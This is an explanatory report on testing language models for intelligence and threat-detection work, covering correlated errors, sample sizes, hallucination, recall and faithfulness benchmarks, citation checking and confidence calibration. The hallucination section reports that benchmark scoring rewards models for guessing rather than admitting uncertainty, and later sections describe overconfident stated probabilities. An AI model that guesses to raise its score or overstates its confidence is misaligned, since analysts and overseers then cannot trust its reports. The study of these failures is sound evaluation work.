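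Many of those errors will be harmless, such as a wrong middle initial, but the ones that matter are in claims the decision depends on. If a plan to board a ship depends on five claims, including the ship's identity and cargo, and each is 98% reliable, there is about a 90% chance that all five are true. Listing those claims before acting shows the reviewer what to check first.

But errors in a report are seldom independent. If a model confuses two companies with similar names, everything it then writes about the company may be false. At one extreme, the 20 claims in a report are either all true or all false, so 98% of reports are entirely true and 2% are entirely false. At the other extreme, no report contains more than one error, and only 60% of reports are free of error. Both cases average 0.4 false claims per report. An official who doesn't know how the errors are related can say only that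 the chance of a fully correct report is between 60% and 98%.

When errors are correlated, fewer reports contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. These reports may also be more convincing, because their false claims agree with one another and a reader looking for contradictions won't find any. If a report is false throughout, comparing even one claim with its source would expose it.

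### Why a second model may not help

Independence matters even more when an agency uses a second check to review the first model's flags. Suppose the second check also has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and it examines the 10,098 flags from the earlier example. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it keeps 98 of the 99 real threats and only about 100 of the 9,999 false flags, which raises precision from 1% to about 50%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first model, it keeps all 10,098 flags and precision stays at 1%.

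On factual questions, models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so using better models may not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from different companies can each consistently give the same wrong answer, although it compared them on only 46 questions and describes the comparison as exploratory.

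Security logs may be different. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) ran five models on attack investigations and counted 37 distinct false positives. One of these came from two models, and each of the others came from only one. This makes sense, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a log has thousands of harmless entries that a model could flag. On this evidence, requiring two models to agree could remove many false alarms. The researchers did not do the same analysis for misses, which leave no flagged entry to compare. Two models could both overlook an unfamiliar kind of attack and close the case. An agency that relies on a second model should measure how often both models raise the same false alarms and how often both miss the same attacks.

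### How much testing a claim needs

A clean test is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3 / n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this formula, which they credit to Hanley, when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The formula works for more than 30 trials. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

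The formula requires 30,000 harmless cases with no false flags for a false positive rate of 0.01%, and 300 real threats with no misses for a miss rate of 1%. If the test produces one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the number of harmless cases needed rises from 30,000 to roughly 47,000.

A model also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true false positive rate is exactly 0.01%, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 harmless cases without an error. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is about 75%. Failing the test doesn't prove that the model is too unreliable, but an agency that wants assurance shouldn't keep repeating the test until the model passes.

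Statisticians have criticised the formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper limit can backfire when people use it in later decisions, and recommends starting from everything already known about the event. Suppose a model has missed none of 300 threats and analysts are known to miss 0.8%. Treating the model's upper limit of 1% as its actual miss rate would make the model look worse than the analysts, although it may well be better. The limit only shows which miss rates the test has ruled out, so an official comparing the two needs a best estimate of each miss rate, with its uncertainty.

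Harmless cases are usually plentiful, but someone still has to confirm that they are harmless. At a base rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 30,000 cases will contain about three real threats. If testers assume that every case is harmless, they will count correct flags on those three as errors and wrongly fail the model.

Real threats are much harder to collect. At the same base rate, a random sample would need 3,000,000 cases to contain 300 threats. A security centre as busy as the one Yang and colleagues measured might see 300 true attack alerts in one to four months, if its staff recognised them all. A counterintelligence service might never see that many. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history.

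Testers therefore use old cases or stage new ones. Old cases include only the threats that somebody caught, which were probably the easier ones, and a model may have read about the famous ones in training. Staged threats are limited to what the testers could think of. Begimher and colleagues built their 794 test cases from 129 patterns found in real incidents. They turned some false alarms into attacks by replaying malicious actions in the same setting, and used a language model to produce variations that engineers reviewed. This is a sensible way to get more test cases from a small number of incidents, but variations on one incident are not independent trials. If each pattern counts as a single trial, a perfect score would put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the error rate, compared with 0.4% for 794 independent cases.

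A test set usually has to contain a much larger share of threats than real life does. Testers can still use it to measure the miss rate, which depends only on the threats, and the false positive rate, which depends only on the harmless cases. But the precision and the model's probabilities have to be corrected for the base rate in actual use. Elkan gives the correction, which is easiest to apply to odds. Suppose that half of the test cases are threats, and that 90% of the cases a model scores at 90% are threats, which is odds of 9 to 1. In use, with one threat in 10,000 cases, the same score means odds of about 9 to 10,000, or a probability of less than 0.1%. The correction assumes that threats and harmless cases look the same in use as they did in the test, and an adversary has a strong incentive to make threats look different.

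### Human analysts make mistakes too

Supporters of language models can reasonably object that human analysts also err, so demanding near perfection from a machine is unfair. Unaided analysts may not reach a false positive rate of 0.01% either, and a standard that no process can meet would keep the present process in place, along with the threats it misses. But the objection supports using a model only once somebody has measured the analysts' error rates.

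Begimher and colleagues offer such a comparison. Their agent detected 97.1% of the attacks in their test, against roughly 85–90% for human analysts, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, against roughly 70–80%. But the human figures come from operational records of work under time pressure and the agent's come from staged cases, so the analysts may have had harder or easier cases. Operational records also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so the true human detection rate could be lower than 85%. The agent may be better at detection, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

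The agency is choosing between its team with the model and its team without it, so it also isn't enough to compare the model alone with an analyst alone. In an invented example, a team receives 10,000 alerts a week, 50 of them real threats, and has time to investigate 1,000. When the analysts choose which alerts to investigate by severity rating, they find 30 threats and miss 20. When the model chooses the 1,000 alerts instead, it passes on 45 of the real threats, and the analysts recognise 40 of those. The team now misses 10 threats instead of 20, even though the model itself misses 10% of them. But a team that already investigates all 10,000 alerts and misses only two threats would miss at least five if it let the same model close 9,000 of the alerts.

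A fair test therefore compares the whole process with the model to the whole process without it. An agency could assign analysts at random to two groups, give both groups the same past cases and the same hours, and let only one group use the model. The groups need different people because an analyst who has already worked on a case can't judge it afresh. Testers would then compare the final decisions, weighting each kind of error as the responsible official specified beforehand. The result would include any effect, good or bad, that reviewers have on the model's error rate.

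Working without the model should be a serious option. The National Academies' *Appendix J*, part of the polygraph study, compares screening policies, including no screening, by their costs and by how many spies remain and how many people are falsely accused. The National Research Council also warns that a test can do better than guessing and still be worse than no test, partly because people who trust an imperfect screen may relax their other precautions. A trial lasting a few days will probably miss that effect.

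Two processes can also have the same error rate but fail in different ways. Ten analysts working separately are unlikely to all overlook the same kind of threat. If all ten rely on one model, however, it might miss that kind of threat every time, and an adversary who discovered the gap could keep using it. The comparison should record which threats each process missed as well as how many.

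## Testing whether the model gets facts right

Once an agency has set its error limits, it can test the model against them, and plain facts are the easiest place to start. A model can take a fact from its training or from a supplied document, and these need separate tests. In a recall test, the model answers questions without any supplied material. In a faithfulness test, the model is given the material, and evaluators check whether its answer reports that material correctly. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

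Summarising an intercept, extracting names from a report and answering questions from an agency's own files all depend mainly on faithfulness. The question about the Chinese ship's cargo did too, since the manifest was there to read. Recall matters when nobody attaches a document, such as when an analyst asks which country a hacking group works for, or a police officer asks whether two football clubs have ever played each other. Many tasks need both. To sort an alert, a model has to read the log entry correctly and recall that the program named in it is an ordinary backup tool. Anyone proposing to use a model should therefore state where the facts for each task will come from, or the testers may run the wrong test.

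### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They attribute such errors to how models first learn from text and how developers score them afterwards.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Even if every sentence in that collection is true, the model will still produce false sentences. The argument for this starts with a task easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this task. Testers count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. They then test this method on an equal mix of true statements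 and random false ones.

With spelling, the judge does well because there are patterns to learn. Birthdays have no pattern. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and the judge does about as well as a coin toss. The main theorem ties this judging task to writing:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

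V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total that its training text gives them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. Both terms are therefore small, so if the judge is wrong half the time, nearly everything the model writes on the subject will be false. When the model lacks the date, it spreads its probability over the whole calendar, and almost all of those dates are wrong.

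Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this happens. In a simplified setting where facts are random and unrelated to one another, the share of facts a model gets wrong after pretraining is at least about the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appeared once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others, and a training text in which many facts appear only once has probably left out many others too. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training text repeats them often. Much of what an intelligence analyst wants to know, such as who directs a small shipping company, is rarely repeated, as with most birthdays, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

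Models can also make mistakes when they have the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" although the word was in the question, probably because models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. A later DeepSeek model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and got it right. Models also repeat errors in their training text.

The second part of the theory explains why models still guess after pretraining, even though developers train them further, partly to stop them from making things up. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.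 The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still rank below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up selecting for guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Anyone who chose between them on accuracy alone would pick the worse model for an intelligence report.

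The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), then answering with probability p of being right earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The rule has the same form as the threshold for acting on a possible threat, so an agency can base the penalty in its own tests on the harm a false statement would do.

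In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the improvement. The method also can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives twice.

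Some test-makers have not moved in the direction that Kalai and colleagues want. Epoch AI, an American research institute, runs a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA called *SimpleQA Verified*. Since August 2026, it has told models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their best guess. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Among the models that Epoch AI tested again, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Asking for a best guess is a sensible way to measure how much a model has learned, because a model that often abstains is no longer mistaken for one that has learned little. But it doesn't measure whether the model would abstain when an analyst asks something it can't answer. The large drop also means that a few short sentences of instructions can change how often a model abstains, so testers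 should use the same instructions that analysts will use.

### How far the theory goes

Critics accept much of this account but question how much of the problem it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to retrieve the fact and the reward for guessing instead of abstaining, but don't test them separately. If the first cause is the main one, better scoring will turn some wrong answers into abstentions but won't help the model get more facts right.

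The incentive to guess is also stronger in some tests than in others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a random guess always has some chance of earning a point on a multiple-choice question, but almost no chance on an open question unless the model has some relevant knowledge. A model asked to name a spy has thousands of names to choose from, so a blind guess would almost never earn a point. The theory therefore explains half-informed guesses on open questions better than pure invention.

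Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the limits of computation and flaws in the data guarantee some hallucination, and that bad scoring makes it worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but few analysts would find it useful. An official does not need to settle this dispute, because approval should depend on how often a model is wrong when it answers enough questions to be useful.

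The paper's four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, put much of the blame on public leaderboards. But developers can reward abstention in their own training, however the leaderboards score it. Some seem to have done so, since models now differ enormously in how often they abstain.

### Measuring recall

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests models' recall with AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program based on GPT-5 drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. Models answer without documents or search, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

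Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in the four grades, then:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Ignoring partly correct answers, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it can't give the right answer. Many readers will mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

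The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and calls the index the Net Score. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model got 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%.

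If A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the share of given answers that are wrong is:

h × (1 − A) / (A + h × (1 − A))

For Fable this is 0.22/0.90, or about 24%. The table gives rounded results for 100 questions, with partly correct answers counted as unanswered.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
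| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it gives an answer, that answer is about three times as likely to be wrong. Fable's nine extra right answers may be worth the additional false leads when an answer only suggests where to search. Carbon is much safer if answers might go into a report with little checking.

A more accurate model can have a higher hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, while the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 100%. Another model answers 20 correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 40, so its rate is 50%. The first model has the higher hallucination rate, but only 10% of its answers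 are wrong, compared with two thirds of the second model's.

When the benchmark came out, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's, despite its much lower hallucination rate. The figures imply that about 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with about 58% of Haiku's. Haiku abstained much more often, but it had also learned much less.

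A model with a very low hallucination rate can also leave analysts with more work. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have left roughly half the questions or more without a full answer. An analyst would then have to look up those answers.

These percentages are not error rates for ordinary work, because the benchmark's makers chose hard questions. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, tried each one on models from many companies, and used the results to keep the set difficult. Version 1.1 then dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, the best index has risen from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 less than a year later. Fable would presumably get far fewer than 24% of its answers wrong on questions about well-known countries and weapons, but it might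 do worse on obscure militias.

The benchmark's questions are all in English, many of the sources are from English-speaking countries, and none of the six fields is intelligence or security. When the benchmark launched, the best model differed from field to field. An agency should use the benchmark to draw up a shortlist of models, then write a few hundred questions of its own in the languages and on the subjects its analysts cover.

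Some of those questions should have no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could reply "NA". Depending on the model, they described the nonexistent species between 0.5% and 92% of the time. The best result came from GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, so size and price are poor guides. Testers could ask about an invented hacking group or arms dealer. Such questions are easy to write, and nobody can dispute the right answer. West Midlands Police could have tested Copilot this way by asking about a few matches that they knew had never taken place.

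### Reading threat reports

A model given a document to work from has less need to guess, but it can still copy the wrong line or add something that isn't there. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, built by Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, is a current test of how faithful models are to their sources. AI agents carry out 120 private legal tasks. Three judges grade each finished document against a list of criteria, and the test also checks it against the task's source documents. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. Intelligence agencies could reasonably adopt this rule, since an otherwise excellent report on a ship is worthless if it invents the cargo. But legal scores won't predict how a model handles intercepts or network logs.

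The closest published evidence for security comes from tests on cyber threat reports, in which companies and researchers describe who attacked whom and how. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, observed that earlier studies with good results had used sentences or short paragraphs. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports, which averaged 3,009 words and covered attacks by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. Each model had to extract the group's name, the campaign (the group plus its starting date), the software vulnerabilities the group exploited and its method of attack. In a separate task, each model received only a group's name and description and had to supply such details from its training.

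The table shows the range across the three models without worked examples or extra training. Precision and recall here are measured on extracted items, not flagged cases.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group name, from the report | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign, from the report | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Attack method, from the report | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Vulnerabilities, from the report | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
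| Vulnerabilities, from training | 0.10–0.21 | 0.06–0.17 |

The models found nearly nine in ten of the vulnerabilities when given the report, but fewer than two in ten from training alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the second task covers every vulnerability a group has exploited rather than those in one campaign. Still, the gap is large enough that an analyst who wants a list of vulnerabilities should give the model the report.

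Even then, about 30% of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues attribute this more to irrelevant detail in the reports than to the models inventing things. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same method, or earlier attacks by the same group, and the models mixed these up with the attack itself. In one example, a model extracted everything correctly from a single paragraph, but when given the whole report, it added extra groups and dates. A reviewer who searches the report for the extra group's name will find it there, so a quick check could miss this error.

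The usual ways of improving a model gave mixed results. Worked examples raised precision on vulnerabilities for all three models but lowered accuracy on group names. Further training on similar reports raised Gemini's precision on attack methods from 0.68 to 0.89 but cut GPT-4o's score on campaigns from 0.72 to 0.58. An agency that customises a model should therefore retest it on every task, including those it was not trying to improve.

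Mezzi and colleagues gave the models the same input ten times, with the settings that should produce the least variation, and concluded that the models were inconsistent. The scores varied only slightly, with an interval around each score at most 0.02 wide when the models worked from reports and 0.06 when they worked from training. But each score is an average over many reports, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model correctly identifies a new vulnerability in a second run but misses one it identified in the first, its score is the same but a company patches different software. Testers should count how many individual answers change as well as how much the score changes.

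The study's models date from 2024, and current ones very probably do better. But the reports are old and public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the extraction task easier than it would be with a new report. Two models also scored 0.02 at classifying groups as, for example, criminal organisations or state actors, which looks wrong because guessing among a few categories would do better. The models and the answer key probably used the labels differently.

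An agency can reduce these problems by testing models on its own recent reports at full length, with a few names and dates changed in the test copies. If a model gives an original name or date, it has answered from its training instead of the report. An analyst would want to know that before trusting the model with a report that corrects an earlier one.

### Conflicting sources and new threats

Threat analysts rarely work from a single report. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined what goes wrong when models work from many in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They tested eight general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven specialised in cyber security. The tasks came from four existing benchmarks and from public databases of vulnerabilities, malware and attacks. These tasks covered the analyst's whole job, from putting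 an event in context to naming the attacker, predicting the next step and recommending a fix.

Results varied widely by task. GPT-5 named the right attacker from a list of candidates 89% of the time, but matched evidence to the right vulnerability only 65% of the time. The specialised models were not generally better. When deciding which systems a vulnerability affected, most of them scored around 0.55 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while GPT-5 scored 0.82.

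Meng and colleagues then sorted the failures into three groups:

| | General models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory knowledge | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Constrained generalisation | 33.7% | 31.1% |

The percentages are shares of the whole dataset, and one case can fall into several groups.

A spurious correlation is a false link that a model infers because two things appear together. Microsoft publishes a monthly bulletin that lists many vulnerabilities. After reading a bulletin and a report that attackers had exploited one of the listed flaws, GPT-5 concluded that the attackers had exploited every listed flaw in the same campaign. Models make the same mistake with common hacking tools when they treat a program that dozens of groups use as the signature of one group.

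Contradictory knowledge means the sources disagree and the model handles the disagreement badly. When attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, some advisories said the patches fixed the problem completely. Others warned that the intruders had left hidden access points that survived the patch. A system built on the Qwen model accepted the claim that the patches were enough. Sources can also conflict because one is out of date, or because two companies use different names for the same malware.

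Constrained generalisation means that a model applies what it has learned poorly to unfamiliar cases. It may describe a new kind of attack as if it were a common old one, or always attribute a piece of malware to the best-known group that uses it. This may be the most serious failure for threat detection, since the attacks that an agency most needs to notice are often new. Old test cases won't reveal it, so testers need some incidents that became public after the model's training ended.

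The categories are useful as a list of what to test, but the percentages are rough. For tasks without a single right answer, Meng and colleagues identified failures mainly by how closely the wording matched a reference text, so a correct answer in different words could count as a failure. Four models then assigned most of the labels. People stepped in only when the models' labels differed or changed, which happened in fewer than 1.8% of cases. Since models often give the same wrong answer, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. The published breakdown also appears inconsistent, because it lists one type of spurious correlation at 17.7% for the specialised models, more than the 11.6% for the whole category.

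### What search and citation fix

Search helps most with the facts a model recalls least reliably. A model that can look up a group's known vulnerabilities doesn't have to guess them, and the gap between the last two rows of Mezzi and colleagues' results suggests how much that could help. Search also gives the model facts from after its training, and analysts can use the citations to see where to check.

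But a model that can search may still guess. Kalai and colleagues say that their theory also covers models with search, because some questions have no answer to find. An adversary's private intention, for example, may not be written down anywhere. When the search finds nothing, the model must again either abstain or make up a plausible answer. Testers should include questions that the document collection can't answer and count how often the model says so.

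A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the benchmark, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software. A model that reads it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. Code names and transliterated Arabic or Chinese names could easily cause the same mistake in intelligence work. The model may then accurately report what real documents say, but about the wrong person.

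A model that uses search can still give wrong answers, because its sources may be wrong. If it reports them faithfully, it will repeat a lie that an adversary has planted or an error from an outdated database, like the one behind the Minab strike. Comparing the answer with its source won't expose either problem. The model's answers should at least give each source's date, so that an analyst can see which of two conflicting reports is newer.

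Software can detect a citation to a nonexistent document by looking it up, but a citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch. For example, the Microsoft bulletin lists every vulnerability that GPT-5 linked to the campaign. An analyst who follows the citation will find the vulnerability's number on the cited page, but no statement that the attackers used it.

Testers should count citations to documents that don't exist separately from citations to real documents that don't support the claim. Suppose a model makes 200 claims with citations, 190 of the citations lead to real documents, and 160 of those documents support the claim. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 95% of the model's citations are genuine, although a fifth of the claims lack support. To find how many claims are supported, testers have to open each cited passage and decide whether it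 supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. They can save time by having the model quote the exact words it relies on. Software can then confirm that the words are in the document, so the tester only has to judge whether they support the claim. Testers should also count the claims without citations, because otherwise a model could improve its score by citing only what is easy to support.

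Several citations may also lead back to one source. A model asked about the Chinese ship could cite a dozen real news outlets in several languages that all support the claim, but nearly everything in their reports would come from the same CNN article.

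## Testing whether the model's confidence can be used

A model that gets 15% of its answers wrong would still be quite useful if it gave lower confidence figures for those answers than for its correct ones. Reviewers could then check the low-confidence answers and spend little time on the rest. Testers can find out whether the model does this during the factual tests, by recording its confidence figure for each answer before they grade it.

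### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers twenty questions about shipping companies and says each time how sure it is:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points too confident |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points too doubtful |

A well-calibrated model would get nine of the first ten right. This one gets seven, so its calibration error on those answers is 20 percentage points. To get one figure for a whole test, testers group the answers by stated confidence, take the size of the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's share of the answers:

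expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the twenty answers this gives ½ × 20 + ½ × 20, or 20 points. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test. Here both are 70%, so the errors in the two groups cancel out and overconfidence is zero. A supplier could truthfully say that this model is not overconfident on average, although its confidence figures are wrong for every answer.

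A low calibration error isn't enough either. If the model had given 70% confidence for all twenty answers, its calibration error would be zero, but a reviewer couldn't tell which six were wrong. A reviewer who can check only some answers needs confidence figures that generally rank right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 50%, the same as a coin toss. A model that gave 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would score 100%, despite being far too confident in its wrong answers.

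Ten answers are too few to judge whether a model's confidence is reliable. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. If a model got only 70 out of 100 right at that confidence, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. But the model generates that number like any other text, and nothing ties it to how often the model is right. These numbers tend to be high and round. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which most were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five. In the same work by Xiong and colleagues, asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability, reduced the calibration error. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-4, asking for four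 candidates instead of one helped on two sets of questions and hurt on a third.

A model can also express doubt in words, such as "probably", or rate its confidence from "very low" to "very high". These words have the same weakness as a stated number, and somebody has to decide what probability each one stands for.

Token probabilities come from the computation itself. Software reads how probable the model made the tokens of its answer, which is easiest when the answer is a single word such as "threat" or "harmless". In a variant called P(True), the software shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "true". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another variant, which looks at the first decimal digit of a stated confidence. If the model gives a 60% probability to writing 9 and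 40% to writing 6, the software takes the middle of each range and averages them:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83

A reader who saw only the printed answer would probably see a figure in the nineties.

Token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. They are especially misleading after a model has reasoned in writing. Once it has written "so the answer must be C", it is almost certain to give C as its final answer, so C gets a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Some suppliers also don't disclose these probabilities.

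The fourth way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model but takes several times as much computation, and it measures only how stable an answer is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. The full-size model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version gave consistent answers less often and was right slightly more often. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from an answer's position in the list.

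Researchers disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study that favours stated numbers over token probabilities, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement over stated numbers. It also shows that the best method can depend on how the methods are compared, even when the answers are the same. An agency should therefore record two or three of these measures when it tests the model on its own work, and keep the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

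### How overconfident models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state probabilities on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from law school entrance tests. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which that average doesn't show. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was 71% confident and 45% right on the logic puzzles, but 83% confident and 99% right on reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

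Logic puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The models were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year, with an average confidence of 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6%. They were underconfident when it had to be within 20 years, with an average confidence of 80.5% against a true probability of 92.0%. Some models had probably memorised the life tables, but the pattern remained in answers that showed no sign of it.

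In threat detection, a reviewer most needs a warning on hard cases, such as an unfamiliar kind of attack, but those are the cases where the model's stated confidence is likely to exceed its accuracy the most.

Models that reason step by step were much better calibrated on LifeEval than those that answer directly. Their average calibration error was 3.7 points, compared with 15, and their confidence followed the true probability far more closely. Most current models reason this way, so they may be better calibrated than the overall averages suggest. But an agency can't assume that a reasoning model is well calibrated. In one of the six tests, models rated their confidence in a set of answers, only 52% of which were true. OpenAI's o3 gave an average confidence of 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4, also a reasoning model, gave 96%.

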